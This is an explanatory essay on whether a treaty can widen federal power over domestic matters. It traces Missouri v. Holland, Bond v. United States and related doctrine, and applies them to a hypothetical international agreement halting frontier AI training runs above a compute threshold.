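# Whether a treaty can widen federal power over domestic matters: Missouri v. Holland, the Bricker Amendment and binding agreements on AI

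## How an international promise becomes law inside the United States

The treaty power is the President's authority to make treaties with other countries, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present. In *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 case about migratory birds, the Supreme Court held that Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it could not have passed that law without the treaty. Senator John Bricker of Ohio led an attempt in the 1950s to reverse the holding by constitutional amendment, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Court was right. The dispute now bears on proposals for international agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

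Suppose the United States promised a group of other countries to stop every training run above a fixed amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A company in California has the chips for such a run and wants to start it. Whether the promise binds the company, which signed nothing, depends on the agreement's form and wording. Penalties for breaking the promise would almost certainly also require an act of Congress.

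### Listed powers and supreme law

Congress may legislate only on certain subjects, under what lawyers call its enumerated powers. *The Constitution of the United States*, the National Archives' transcription of the original text, lists most of these powers in Article I, section 8, including those over taxes, bankruptcies, post offices and the navy. Most federal economic regulation rests on one of them, the commerce power, which covers commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". The list does not mention computing or include a general power to forbid dangerous activities.

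The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, says that powers "not delegated to the United States" are "reserved to the States respectively, or to the people" (text from the Reagan Library). James Madison had described the same arrangement earlier in *Federalist* No. 39, writing that the states keep "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty over all other objects" (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's essay on the amendment). California can therefore regulate an AI company without relying on a power listed in the Constitution, but Congress cannot.

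The list of Congress's powers ends with the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the powers already listed and "all other Powers vested by this Constitution" in the federal government or its officers. Those other powers include the power to make treaties, which Article II gives to the President and the Senate. A law that carries out a treaty therefore has some basis in the text even when its subject is not on Congress's list. The dispute over *Missouri v. Holland* is about how far this basis lets Congress go beyond the list.

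The Supremacy Clause in Article VI makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow even when their own state's law conflicts. A valid federal statute prohibiting the training run would therefore override a California statute expressly permitting it. Article I, section 10 also bars California and every other state from making treaties, and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any lesser "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power.

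### Four forms the promise could take

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, sorts American commitments to other countries by who must agree to them on the American side. Four kinds of commitment matter for AI.

| Form | Who must agree | Legal obligation to other countries? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The President and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
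| Congressional-executive agreement | The President and ordinary majorities of both houses of Congress | Yes | North American Free Trade Agreement |
| Sole executive agreement | The President alone | Yes | Vietnam Peace Agreement (1973) |
| Non-binding instrument | The executive branch alone | No | Helsinki Accords (1975) |

In international law, the word "treaty" covers every binding agreement between states, including executive agreements, but in American usage it means only those that go to the Senate. Treaties in the American sense and executive agreements have the same status under international law, according to the American Law Institute's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments*, a draft prepared for its members' 2026 meeting.

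The executive branch negotiates a treaty, the Senate votes on it, and the President, not the Senate, ratifies it. If all 100 senators are present, 34 can block it. The Senate may attach conditions to its consent, and the President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. The House of Representatives has no vote.

A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in both the House and the Senate, rather than the two-thirds vote of the Senate that a treaty needs. Congress can approve such an agreement beforehand, as it did in 1792 when it let the Postmaster General arrange the exchange of mail with foreign post offices, or afterwards, as it did in 2020 for the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Tariffs have been the main source of these agreements. Justia's *International Agreements Without Senate Approval* recounts how the Supreme Court in 1892 rejected the objection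 that a tariff statute had given the President the treaty power. But the Court has never directly ruled on whether a congressional-executive agreement can do everything a treaty can. Presidents also make agreements under earlier treaties, relying on the consent the Senate gave to those treaties.

A sole executive agreement rests on the President's own constitutional powers, such as commanding the armed forces or recognizing foreign governments. The Supreme Court has upheld such agreements that settled financial claims between countries. How much further the power goes is uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has recently cited the President's authority alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement that set up the Board of Peace, without explaining in detail why that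 authority was enough.

The United States now makes few of its international agreements as treaties. The American Law Institute's draft cites counts of 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in the first fifty years under the Constitution, compared with 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Even so, a study of the years 1946 to 1972, which the draft also cites, found that only 5.5 percent of agreements rested on presidential authority alone, while 88.3 percent rested at least partly on a statute.

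A non-binding instrument is a written understanding that creates no legal obligation, though breaking it may harm a government politically. The Congressional Research Service lists a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI among the instruments that the State Department has reported. Congress does not vote on these texts, and until September 2023 the executive branch had no general duty even to report them. It must now report the significant ones, with exceptions for the military and the intelligence agencies. *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that nearly a third of the 311 agreements and instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025 had reached Congress late. A non-binding instrument does not change existing American law, so it would not affect the California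 company's legal obligations.

### An obligation abroad and a law at home

An agreement that binds the United States may still not bind the company. The United States must meet its obligations to the other parties from the day the agreement enters into force, and if it doesn't, their governments can protest and negotiate. The Supreme Court said in 1884 that a treaty ordinarily depends for its enforcement on "the interest and the honor of the governments" that are parties to it. An American judge needs more than the international obligation to order a company to switch off its machines.

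Courts apply a self-executing treaty as domestic law without a further act of Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008) that such a treaty has "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification". Congress must pass a statute, called implementing legislation, to carry out any other treaty at home.

Whether courts can enforce a treaty without further action by Congress can depend on a verb. In 1829 the Court considered a treaty with Spain which said that certain land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read this as a pledge that Congress would confirm the grants later, so courts could not yet act on it. Four years later the justices considered the Spanish version, which translates as "shall remain ratified and confirmed", and decided that the grants had not needed confirmation by Congress. In *Medellin* the Court read the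 phrase "undertakes to comply" in the United Nations Charter much as Marshall had read the 1829 clause, as a pledge of later action. Courts would probably read an AI agreement in which each party "undertakes to prohibit" large training runs the same way, and could not enforce it until Congress acted. The Senate can also settle the point in advance by consenting to a treaty on the understanding that it is not self-executing.

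For some subjects the treaty's wording may not matter, because courts think a statute is required. Under Article I, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law", and bills for raising revenue must start in the House, which takes no part in making treaties. Mulligan collects lower-court decisions on this point. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 1978 that a treaty cannot spend money by itself. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes California, wrote in 1980 that treaty rules "that penalize individuals" need domestic legislation to take effect. The Supreme Court has not decided the question directly, but relying on self-execution would be reckless for an agreement that threatened the company's directors with prison or called for salaried federal inspectors. A prohibition with no penalty or budget might escape this reasoning,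 but it would be a weak way to stop a training run.

Not everyone accepts that a treaty can be supreme law and yet unenforceable in court. *Self-Executing Treaties*, published online by Cambridge University Press in 2017, calls the distinction "a judicially invented notion" and contrasts it with the Supremacy Clause, which covers "all Treaties". According to the article, George Washington's view that every properly ratified treaty becomes the law of the land was widely shared for about forty years. *Executing Foster v. Neilson* (Sloss, 2012) describes the modern debate as one between "transnationalists" and "nationalists", in which the nationalists generally oppose self-execution and favour a limited role for judges. The textual objection is a good one, because "all" is hard to read as "some". But it would do little for an AI agreement, since the problems with penalties and spending come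 from other parts of the Constitution.

So the promise usually goes to Congress. Whether Congress must keep it was disputed in 1796, when the House had to vote money for the Jay Treaty with Great Britain. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had no moral power to refuse, because the treaty had pledged the nation's faith. Madison, by then a congressman, replied that a legislature has to deliberate, and that a House with no choice would be "the mere instrument of the will of another department". No court has settled the matter. In practice nobody can make Congress legislate. If it does nothing, the United States may be breaking its promise to a dozen governments while the company in California trains its model without breaking any American law. The President cannot act in Congress's place either, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Medellin* that turning such a treaty into domestic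 law is the job of Congress.

### When a treaty and a statute conflict

A self-executing treaty ranks with a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution. When such a treaty conflicts with a federal statute, courts apply whichever is later, which the Supreme Court in 1888 called the "latest expression of the sovereign will". A treaty that is not self-executing does not displace existing law until Congress acts.

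If a self-executing treaty forbade the company's training run and Congress later passed an act permitting it, an American court would apply the act. The company could go ahead, but the United States would still be bound to the other countries, whose remedy would be diplomacy. The same would be true if Congress had carried out the treaty by statute, because a later Congress could repeal that statute. Although a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, ordinary majorities of both houses and the President's signature are enough to end its domestic effect.

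Congressional-executive agreements have the same rank as statutes and follow the same rule. Sole executive agreements are weaker. They can override state law, but lower courts have held that a conflicting federal statute prevails over them on matters within Congress's express authority.

### Two separate questions

People arguing about treaties and federal power tend to conflate the question of what a treaty may cover with the question of what Congress may enact to carry it out.

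The Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, but Article II has no such list for the treaties that the President and the Senate make. One can read this silence as leaving them free to make promises about anything nations negotiate over, including matters the states would otherwise control, or look for limits elsewhere in the Constitution.

Only when a valid treaty needs a statute does it matter what Congress may enact, and that dispute is over the Necessary and Proper Clause. Under *Missouri v. Holland*, a valid treaty is enough to support the law that carries it out, even if none of Congress's enumerated powers covers the subject. The rival reading limits Congress to the powers it had without the treaty. A lawyer who takes the rival view can agree that the United States may promise other countries to halt a training run in California, but will still ask which enumerated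 power allows Congress to halt it.

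## What the Supreme Court decided in Missouri v. Holland and Bond v. United States

Congress first tried to protect migratory birds without a treaty, and the courts stopped it. On March 4, 1913, President William Howard Taft signed the annual spending bill for the Department of Agriculture. One paragraph placed wild ducks, geese, woodcock and all other migratory game and insect-eating birds within the "custody and protection" of the federal government. The department was to set closed seasons, and anyone who shot a protected bird out of season risked a $100 fine, ninety days in jail or both. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Taft later said he thought the bird provisions were unconstitutional and would have vetoed the bill if he had known what was in it.

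His doubt is understandable, because Congress's enumerated powers do not mention birds and the states regulated hunting. In *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), the Supreme Court had treated the wild game within a state as common property that the state held in trust for its people.

In *United States v. Shauver* (1914), Trieber, a federal trial judge in Arkansas, threw out an indictment under the new statute. The government's lawyers had argued that migrating birds were federal property, which Congress may regulate under Article IV, and that the nation must have the power to protect them because no single state could. Trieber cited *Geer* to reject the property argument. He answered the argument from necessity by quoting a 1907 decision in which the Supreme Court had denied that Congress holds unlisted powers over whatever concerns the whole nation. He wrote that if the country wanted Congress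 to protect the birds, the people could amend the Constitution.

The government's lawyers had conceded that the commerce power did not cover the birds, but they changed their minds and asked for a rehearing. They now argued that a bird flying across a state line passes from one state's ownership to another's, much as goods do in trade. Trieber thought that *Geer* ruled out this argument too, though he sympathized with conservation and hoped the government would appeal.

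The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (1915) agreed with him in the case of George McCullagh, who was accused of shooting forty wild ducks on an April day when Kansas law allowed it. The judge compared the bird statute to a national law of marriage and divorce, which might do "inestimable good" but Congress had no power to pass. A later ruling excerpted in vLex's *United States v. Shauver* lists state court decisions from Maine and Kansas alongside these two.

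### A treaty with Britain and a lawsuit from Missouri

Some supporters of the statute had wanted a treaty from the start. Senator Elihu Root suggested that the United States sign one first, according to Princeton University's *Missouri v. Holland*, a teaching text that follows the scholar Clement Vose. A month after the statute became law, Senator George McLean, one of its sponsors, introduced a resolution asking for negotiations. Root's *Report amending S. R. 25* dealt with a request that the President propose a bird convention to other governments. The Senate passed such a resolution shortly before Trieber ruled.

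The Justice Department at first defended the 1913 statute in the Supreme Court. According to the government's brief in *Missouri v. Holland*, posted online by Lone Dissent, the justices heard argument in *Shauver* in the term that began in October 1915 and then ordered the lawyers to argue it again. Meanwhile, American diplomats negotiated a treaty and Congress passed a new statute, so the government dropped its appeal and the Court never ruled on the 1913 statute. The Princeton text, by contrast, describes the department as unwilling to press the case in the Supreme Court.

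The United States concluded the treaty with Britain on August 16, 1916. Britain handled Canada's foreign policy at the time, as the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* explains. With some exceptions, the treaty banned hunting migratory game birds from March 10 to September 1 and protected insect-eating birds all year. It also limited the open season to three and a half months. In Article VIII, each government agreed to take the necessary measures itself or to "propose" them to its "law-making bodies". Congress fulfilled this promise of later legislation on July 3, 1918 by passing the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which prohibited killing, capturing or selling the birds except as the Secretary of Agriculture allowed.

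The new statute did much better in court. Three federal trial courts upheld it, including the Arkansas court that had rejected the 1913 version.

One of the three was in Missouri. In 1919 the state's legislature told its attorney general, Frank McAllister, to look into stopping the federal game inspectors. McAllister was a keen duck hunter, and Ray Holland, the federal game warden, caught him poaching. McAllister sued Holland to stop him from enforcing the Act. The trial court dismissed the suit but, according to an excerpt in vLex's *United States v. Samples*, thought the Act would have been unconstitutional without the treaty.

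Missouri's lawyers told the Supreme Court that nobody would have ratified a constitution under which a treaty could "take food from the tables of their people". They warned that the President and Senate could also use a treaty to force the sale of opium on a state, or to hand a whole state to a foreign power. They also proposed a narrower ruling that would leave the treaty alone and strike down only the Act, on the ground that Congress had no power to pass it.

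The government replied that the Act was valid under the commerce and property powers even without a treaty, and that in any case Congress may pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty. It also argued that if the federal government could not negotiate on a subject, no American government could, because the states cannot make treaties.

### Holmes's opinion

On April 19, 1920, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the treaty and the Act by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the majority opinion, which is about five pages long. Justices Willis Van Devanter and Mahlon Pitney dissented without giving reasons, so it is unclear whether they objected to the treaty, the Act or both.

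Holmes began with the Tenth Amendment, on which Missouri had based its case. He wrote that citing the amendment was "not enough", because Article II expressly delegates the power to make treaties. Missouri had to show that the treaty power did not extend to protecting migratory birds.

Holmes then dealt with the statute in a single sentence. If the treaty is valid, he wrote, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" as a necessary and proper means of exercising a federal power. Lawyers cite *Missouri v. Holland* mainly for this sentence. Holmes gave no argument for it and did not mention Missouri's suggestion that the treaty could be valid even if the Act was not.

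Missouri argued that the President and Senate cannot do by treaty what Congress could not do by statute. The rulings in Arkansas and Kansas were meant to show that Congress could not regulate migratory birds by statute. Holmes declined to say whether those rulings were right, because even correct decisions about what Congress can do alone "cannot be accepted as a test of the treaty power".

Holmes gave a textual reason and a practical one. The Supremacy Clause requires federal statutes to be made "in pursuance" of the Constitution, but it refers to treaties made "under the authority of the United States". Holmes thought this difference in wording might mean that treaties face a looser standard. He also reasoned that an emergency might arise which Congress could meet only with a treaty and a statute together. He wrote that one should not lightly assume that the United States lacks a power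 which every civilized government must have.

The practical reason is the better of the two. Missouri's lawyers had already offered a more ordinary explanation of the wording. They said it kept alive the treaties made under the Articles of Confederation, which could not have been made in pursuance of a Constitution that did not yet exist. Holmes did not respond to this, but he was cautious about his own reading. He wrote only that it was "open to question" whether the authority of the United States meant more than following the correct formalities.

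Taken alone, that remark would make any properly signed and approved treaty valid, whatever it contained. But Holmes immediately added that he did not mean there were "no qualifications to the treaty-making power", only that "they must be ascertained in a different way". He did not say what the qualifications were or how a court should find them. (In *Reid v. Covert*, a 1957 case about criminal trials of civilians, the Court found one in the guarantees of individual rights.)

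Holmes wrote that the bird treaty did not contravene any "prohibitory words" in the Constitution, meaning provisions that forbid something outright, as Article I forbids the United States to grant titles of nobility. That left Missouri to rely on what he called "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment". He said the framers had "created an organism" whose growth they could not have foreseen, and that judges had to read the amendment in light of what the country had become.

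Holmes gave little weight to Missouri's claim that it owned the birds. He reasoned that ownership begins with possession, and nobody possesses a wild bird that arrived today and may be a thousand miles away in a week. He also saw no problem with federal officers enforcing the treaty in Missouri, since most federal law operates inside the states. The Court had long allowed treaties to override state law on matters such as the confiscation of property and the inheritance of land.

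Holmes turned to the particular treaty only at the end of the opinion. He wrote that it protected a national interest "of very nearly the first magnitude", because the birds were food and ate the insects that attacked forests and crops. The United States could protect them only by acting with another country. The birds stayed only briefly in any one state. He called relying on the states "vain" and wrote that without the treaty and the statute there might soon be no birds left.

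### Which parts of the opinion bind later courts

Later courts have to follow a decision's holding (the rulings the judges needed to reach their result) but may ignore the judges' other remarks.

Holmes could have upheld the Act under the commerce or property power, as the government had invited him to, but he left open whether Congress could have protected the birds without a treaty. So to uphold the Act, he had to rule both that a treaty may cover a subject on which Congress could not otherwise legislate and that Congress may pass a statute to carry out such a treaty. Both rulings are therefore part of the holding. He gave the second only one short sentence, which makes it less persuasive, but lower courts must still follow it.

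The comment about formalities is dictum, because Holmes raised a question there without answering it. The "organism" passage is also dictum, about how to read the Constitution in general. The sentence about qualifications decides nothing, but it prevents anyone from citing the case for an unlimited treaty power.

The closing passage is harder to classify. The Princeton text raises the question of whether Holmes wavered between a broad claim of federal power and a narrower one that depended on the particular facts about birds. On the narrow reading, a treaty can reach a subject normally left to the states only when it serves a major national interest that requires another country's help. Weighing such facts may have been the "different way" of finding limits that Holmes mentioned but did not explain. But this could restrict only what a treaty may cover, because his sentence about the statute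 requires only that the treaty be valid.

An agreement on frontier AI would easily pass part of the narrow test, since no government can stop training runs in other countries by passing a law at home. It would do worse on the part about movement, because the chips in a data centre, unlike migratory birds, stay in one state. A defender of the agreement would have to argue that the finished model, or the harm it does, crosses the border.

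### Carol Bond and the Chemical Weapons Convention

For much of the twentieth century, the federal government had little need for the holding in *Missouri v. Holland*. Lofgren (1986), in *Missouri v. Holland 252 U.S. 416 (1920)*, attributes this to the broader readings of the commerce power and other federal powers that the Court routinely accepted after 1937. The holding came back before the justices in *Bond v. United States*, a case that began with a private quarrel.

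Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in *Bond v. United States* (2014) describes how the case began. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another toxic chemical on Amazon. Over the following months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to give her a rash. Haynes could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. The local police took no action. Postal inspectors put up cameras, which filmed Bond stealing an envelope from the mailbox and stuffing a chemical into the muffler of Haynes's car.

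Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The weapons charge came from a statute that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that is not self-executing and had 190 parties by the time of the decision. Congress copied the treaty's definitions almost word for word. Under the statute, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm a person or an animal. It counts as a chemical weapon unless the person who has it intends it for a peaceful purpose. The penalty is prison for any number of years, or life imprisonment or execution if a victim dies.

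Bond pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial judge sentenced her to six years in prison. She argued that the statute went beyond Congress's enumerated powers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that a private person may raise such an objection, and sent the case back. The federal appeals court then rejected her objection on the merits, relying on Holmes's statement in Missouri v. Holland.

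The government often defends federal criminal statutes under the commerce power, and it could have tried to do so in *Bond*. But its lawyers had told the trial court that they were not relying on that power, which left the treaty as the only support for the conviction. If they had kept the commerce argument, the justices might have had an easier way to uphold the statute, and the case would have been a weaker test of the treaty power.

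Bond asked the Court to limit or overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. She argued that if the appeals court was right, the federal government could escape every limit on its authority by ratifying a treaty first. The government answered that the Court had never held that a statute carrying out a valid treaty exceeded Congress's powers. It added that doing so now might make other countries less willing to trust American promises.

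### The clear-statement rule

Roberts and the five justices who joined him did not decide the constitutional question, so they left *Missouri v. Holland* as it was. Courts normally avoid such a question when they can settle a case on another ground. Roberts found that ground in the wording of the 1998 statute, which he concluded did not cover what Bond had done.

He used a clear-statement rule, under which a court will not read a federal statute as intruding on state authority unless Congress plainly said that it should. The Court had applied the rule before *Bond*. In 1971 it considered a statute that could have been read to make it a federal crime for a convicted felon to have any gun, and it required prosecutors to prove a link to interstate commerce. In 2000 it held that a federal arson statute did not cover an owner-occupied private house. The majority in *Bond* treated the punishment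 of local crime as perhaps the clearest example of a power that belongs to the states.

A clear-statement rule applies only when there is some doubt about a statute's meaning. Roberts found that doubt in the definition's "improbably broad reach", in the serious consequences of applying it literally, and in the lack of any apparent need to do so in a law that came from a treaty about warfare and terrorism. He wrote that the literal definition would cover the detergent under a kitchen sink and make a federal criminal of a parent who thought about poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. He also reasoned that nobody speaking ordinary English would call Bond's chemicals chemical weapons, and he saw no sign that Congress had wanted to make every local poisoning a federal case.

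He did not think the convention required a different result. It required each country to carry out its obligations "in accordance with its constitutional processes", which in the United States could mean leaving local crimes to the states. Pennsylvania had laws against assault and harassment that probably covered Bond's conduct. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that no international incident would follow if federal prosecutors did not pursue her case.

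Roberts stressed that the case depended on an "exceptional convergence of factors". *Bond* narrowed the reach of the weapons statute, but the statute remains in force, and the government can still use it against terrorists, assassins and people who threaten mass suffering.

### The objection that the majority misread the statute

All nine justices agreed that Bond's chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but three thought the majority had misread the statute. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued that Bond's chemicals met Congress's definition of a chemical weapon. He argued that courts must follow a statute's definition of a term even when it departs from ordinary speech, because otherwise there would be little use in defining it.

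Scalia accepted the clear-statement rule but denied that it applied. In the gun case, the Court had used the rule to choose between two readings only after finding the statute ambiguous by the usual methods. In his view, Roberts had used consequences he disliked to make clear words ambiguous. Scalia joked that Congress would now have to end its definitions with "and we really mean it".

Scalia also thought the majority had made the statute worse. In his view, the law Congress wrote was too broad but clear. Now people would have to guess whether an ordinary person would associate their chemicals with warfare, and they could go to prison if they guessed wrong. Roberts had explained how to judge a chemical that someone has used, partly by the circumstances. But the statute also covers possessing and stockpiling chemicals, and Scalia asked what makes a chemical a weapon while it is stored in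 a cupboard.

Roberts replied that courts always read statutes against certain background assumptions. They presume, for example, that a crime requires a guilty state of mind even when the text does not mention one. Scalia answered that Congress knows about that presumption and can draft accordingly, whereas in 1998 nobody could have known that a court would narrow a definition because it was broader than ordinary usage. Scalia has the stronger case on the words of the statute. The majority reached a sensible result for Bond without ruling on the treaty power, but it made the statute harder to apply to the next defendant.

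### How the justices divided on the treaty power

Three justices thought the statute did cover Bond, so they could not avoid the question of whether it was constitutional. All three would have ruled for her on constitutional grounds, but they disagreed about which grounds. Scalia argued that Congress may carry out a treaty only with the powers it already has, and only Thomas joined that part of his opinion. Thomas argued in a separate opinion that treaties may not regulate purely domestic affairs. Scalia joined all of that opinion and Alito joined most of it, according to the list of votes in Willamette Law Online's *Bond v. United States* (2014).

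| Justices in *Bond* | Did the statute cover Bond's conduct? | Would have limited what Congress may enact to carry out a treaty | Would have limited what a treaty may cover | On the Court at the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Did not reach the question | Did not reach the question | Yes |
| Kennedy, Ginsburg, Breyer | No | Did not reach the question | Did not reach the question | No |
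| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thomas | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alito | Yes | Did not join this part | Yes | Yes |

In *Bond*, two of the nine justices were ready to reject Holmes's sentence about the statute, and three were ready to restrict the subjects of treaties. Scalia died in 2016 and Ginsburg in 2020, while Kennedy retired in 2018 and Breyer in 2022. Their successors, Justices Gorsuch, Barrett, Kavanaugh and Jackson, had no part in the case. Thomas is now the only sitting justice who voted in *Bond* to limit what Congress may enact to carry out a treaty, and he would need four colleagues to make a majority. He and Alito would need three to limit treaties themselves. The opinion that Roberts, Sotomayor and Kagan joined took no side, so it does not show that they support Holmes.

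### What the rule would demand of an AI statute

If Congress implemented an AI agreement as it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, by copying the treaty's definitions into a statute, the statute might forbid anyone to develop, possess or use a "dangerous AI system". It might define that as any software capable of causing death, lasting injury or serious financial loss, except when intended for a peaceful purpose. Read literally, this would cover a man who uses a chatbot on his laptop to write threatening letters to a neighbour.

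After *Bond*, a court would very probably find that it does not cover him. States already punish threats. Few people would call his laptop a dangerous AI system in ordinary conversation, and the foreign governments that signed the agreement would not care whether he went to federal or state prison. If negotiators had made a definition broad so that nobody could escape it, an American court would read it narrowly because of that breadth.

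The California company with a giant training run is in a weaker position than the man with the laptop. Stopping such runs would be the whole purpose of the agreement, and training frontier models is not a crime that states have traditionally handled, so most of Roberts's reasons in Bond would not apply. The company's lawyers could still point out that Roberts listed land and water use among the areas where the Court has demanded clarity from Congress, and that an order closing a data centre affects both. They could also argue that the word "dangerous" fits poorly when a model's training is unfinished.

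Congress could avoid most of this problem by drafting carefully. It could prohibit training any model with more than a fixed amount of compute, instead of prohibiting dangerous systems in general. It could also state that the prohibition covers training runs that take place entirely within one state, even if that state's law allows them. If Congress wanted to displace state AI laws more widely, it should say so explicitly too, because courts presume that federal statutes leave state law in place.

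An AI statute would need a provision covering training runs abroad, because American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. Roberts noted that the chemical weapons law overcame this presumption by expressly covering offences that Americans commit in other countries. Without such a provision, an American company might avoid the AI statute by moving its training run overseas.

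If the drafting fails and a court narrows the statute, the United States could face a diplomatic problem because it could still owe other governments a prohibition that its own prosecutors cannot enforce. Roberts did not have to face this problem because he doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention applied to Bond's conduct. The problem would be harder to ignore if an agreement expressly required each country to punish small-scale misuse of AI.

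If Congress drafts a statute that clearly covers conduct inside a single state, a court cannot avoid the question of federal power as Roberts did in *Bond*. Lower courts would still have to follow *Missouri v. Holland*. But if the government again relied on the treaty alone, without the commerce power, the Supreme Court would have to decide whether Holmes's sentence was right.

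## The case that a treaty does widen Congress's power

Holmes left the argument out of his sentence about the statute, and later scholars have had to supply it. The fullest defence is Golove (2000), *Treaty-Making and the Nation*, a law review article of some 240 pages. David Golove wrote it to answer Curtis Bradley, another law professor, who wanted the Supreme Court to overrule *Missouri v. Holland*. Louis Henkin, who wrote the leading treatise on American foreign affairs law, also defended the decision, as do the law professors Martin Lederman and David Sloss.

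### The words of the Constitution

Article I says that Congress "shall have Power" to regulate commerce, and Article II uses the same words to give the President and Senate the power to make treaties. The framers could have listed the permitted kinds of treaty, such as treaties of peace, alliance and commerce, or confined treaties to subjects on which Congress may legislate. Because they did neither, Golove concludes that the treaty power is a separate power, not just another way of using Congress's powers.

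If that is right, the Tenth Amendment does not help the states, because the Constitution gives the treaty power to the federal government and denies it to the states.

The Necessary and Proper Clause then lets Congress pass statutes to carry out the treaty, because the clause covers the treaty power. Golove calls this the least controversial part of Holmes's opinion. Without that authority to legislate, he writes, the government could take on obligations "which it would find itself powerless to enforce".

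It became controversial in 2005, when the law professor Nicholas Rosenkranz argued that the clause supports laws that help the President make treaties, but not laws that carry out treaties already made. Scalia adopted this reading in *Bond*. Sloss (2015), in *Choosing the Lesser of Two Evils*, replies that other governments will sign treaties with the United States only if they expect it to keep them, so a law that carries out one treaty helps the President make later ones. Meyer, in *Trick or Treaty Power*, adds that the law sometimes comes before the treaty. Some treaties take effect only after the parties have passed the necessary laws, and a President may wait for Congress to act before joining.

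Meyer's argument is sound for the treaties it covers. Sloss's is looser, because almost anything that improves the country's reputation would make treaties easier to negotiate.

A better answer comes from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court's leading decision on the Necessary and Proper Clause. The Constitution lets Congress "establish Post Offices", and on a narrow reading that power ends once the post office opens. Marshall pointed out that Congress had nevertheless had the mail carried and punished people who stole letters. It would be just as odd for the treaty power to end at ratification. In Just Security's *Stepping back from the precipice in Bond*, Golove and Lederman warn that Rosenkranz's reading would cast doubt on a huge part of the federal code. The comparison is weakened, though, by the fact that laws against mail theft protect one federal service, whereas treaties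 can deal with almost anything, so the same generous reading gives Congress much more power.

Henkin's treatise offered another textual argument, which defenders should drop. He wrote that a draft of the Necessary and Proper Clause had expressly covered the enforcement of treaties until the framers removed the words as superfluous. In a brief in *Bond*, the Cato Institute (2013) called this historical claim "simply, demonstrably false". The words had been in a draft of the clause about calling out the militia.

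Henkin also had a bolder theory, that Congress may legislate on anything that affects foreign relations, with or without a treaty. If that is right, *Missouri v. Holland* hardly matters. Golove finds the theory attractive but does not rely on it, because it rests partly on *Missouri v. Holland* and using it to defend the case would be circular.

### What a treaty can do without Congress

If the President and two thirds of the senators can displace a state's hunting law with a self-executing treaty, the state seems no worse off when the House must also agree. If treaties do not widen Congress's power, federal power over the same birds could depend on whether the negotiators wrote that hunting "is prohibited" or that each party "undertakes to prohibit" it.

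*Ware v. Hylton* (1796) showed that a treaty can override state law by itself. During the Revolutionary War, Virginia let residents who owed money to British merchants pay it into a state loan office instead, and treated the debts as settled. The peace treaty of 1783 then promised that creditors on either side would "meet with no lawful Impediment" to recovering what they were owed. When British creditors sued, the debtors relied on the state law. According to Golove, the justices agreed unanimously that the treaty was valid and overrode conflicting state laws. Justice James Iredell dissented only because he thought the treaty did not revive debts already paid to the state.

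*Ware* is strong evidence that a treaty can reach matters outside Congress's legislative powers, because the Confederation Congress, which made the peace, had almost no such powers. It is weaker evidence that a treaty can widen Congress's power to pass statutes, since the creditors did not need a statute. The debts were also owed to foreigners and the treaty ended a war, so the case is weak evidence about treaties on local matters.

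Defenders also cite *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890), in which French nephews claimed a share of their American uncle's land. Justice Stephen Field ruled for them and wrote that the treaty power extends to "all proper subjects of negotiation" between governments. He added that a treaty could not change the character of a state's government, give away a state's territory without the state's consent, or do what the Constitution forbids.

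Field described the treaty power broadly, but the Court did not need such a broad description to decide the case. The land was in Washington, D.C., where Congress can legislate on any subject, so no state's authority was at stake. The treaty with France also left state law in place. It gave French citizens land rights only where state law already allowed them, and the President promised only to recommend that the other states change their laws.

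The claim that a statute intrudes no further than a treaty is true when both only displace state law. But the Migratory Bird Treaty Act also imposes penalties, which a treaty probably cannot do by itself. Defenders can answer that the limits on treaties imposing penalties or spending money protect the role of Congress, particularly the House, and so don't matter once Congress has voted. That seems right if the statute does only what the treaty requires. A statute that went further would intrude more than the treaty does, and the treaty would not justify the difference.

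Carlos Vázquez, another law professor, has suggested a limit of this kind. According to Hollis (2015), in *An Intersubjective Treaty Power*, Vázquez would let Congress go beyond its other powers to carry out a treaty that imposes obligations, but not one that only states aspirations. Congress could therefore use this added power for a treaty requiring each country to stop training runs above a fixed size, but not for one that encouraged "responsible innovation."

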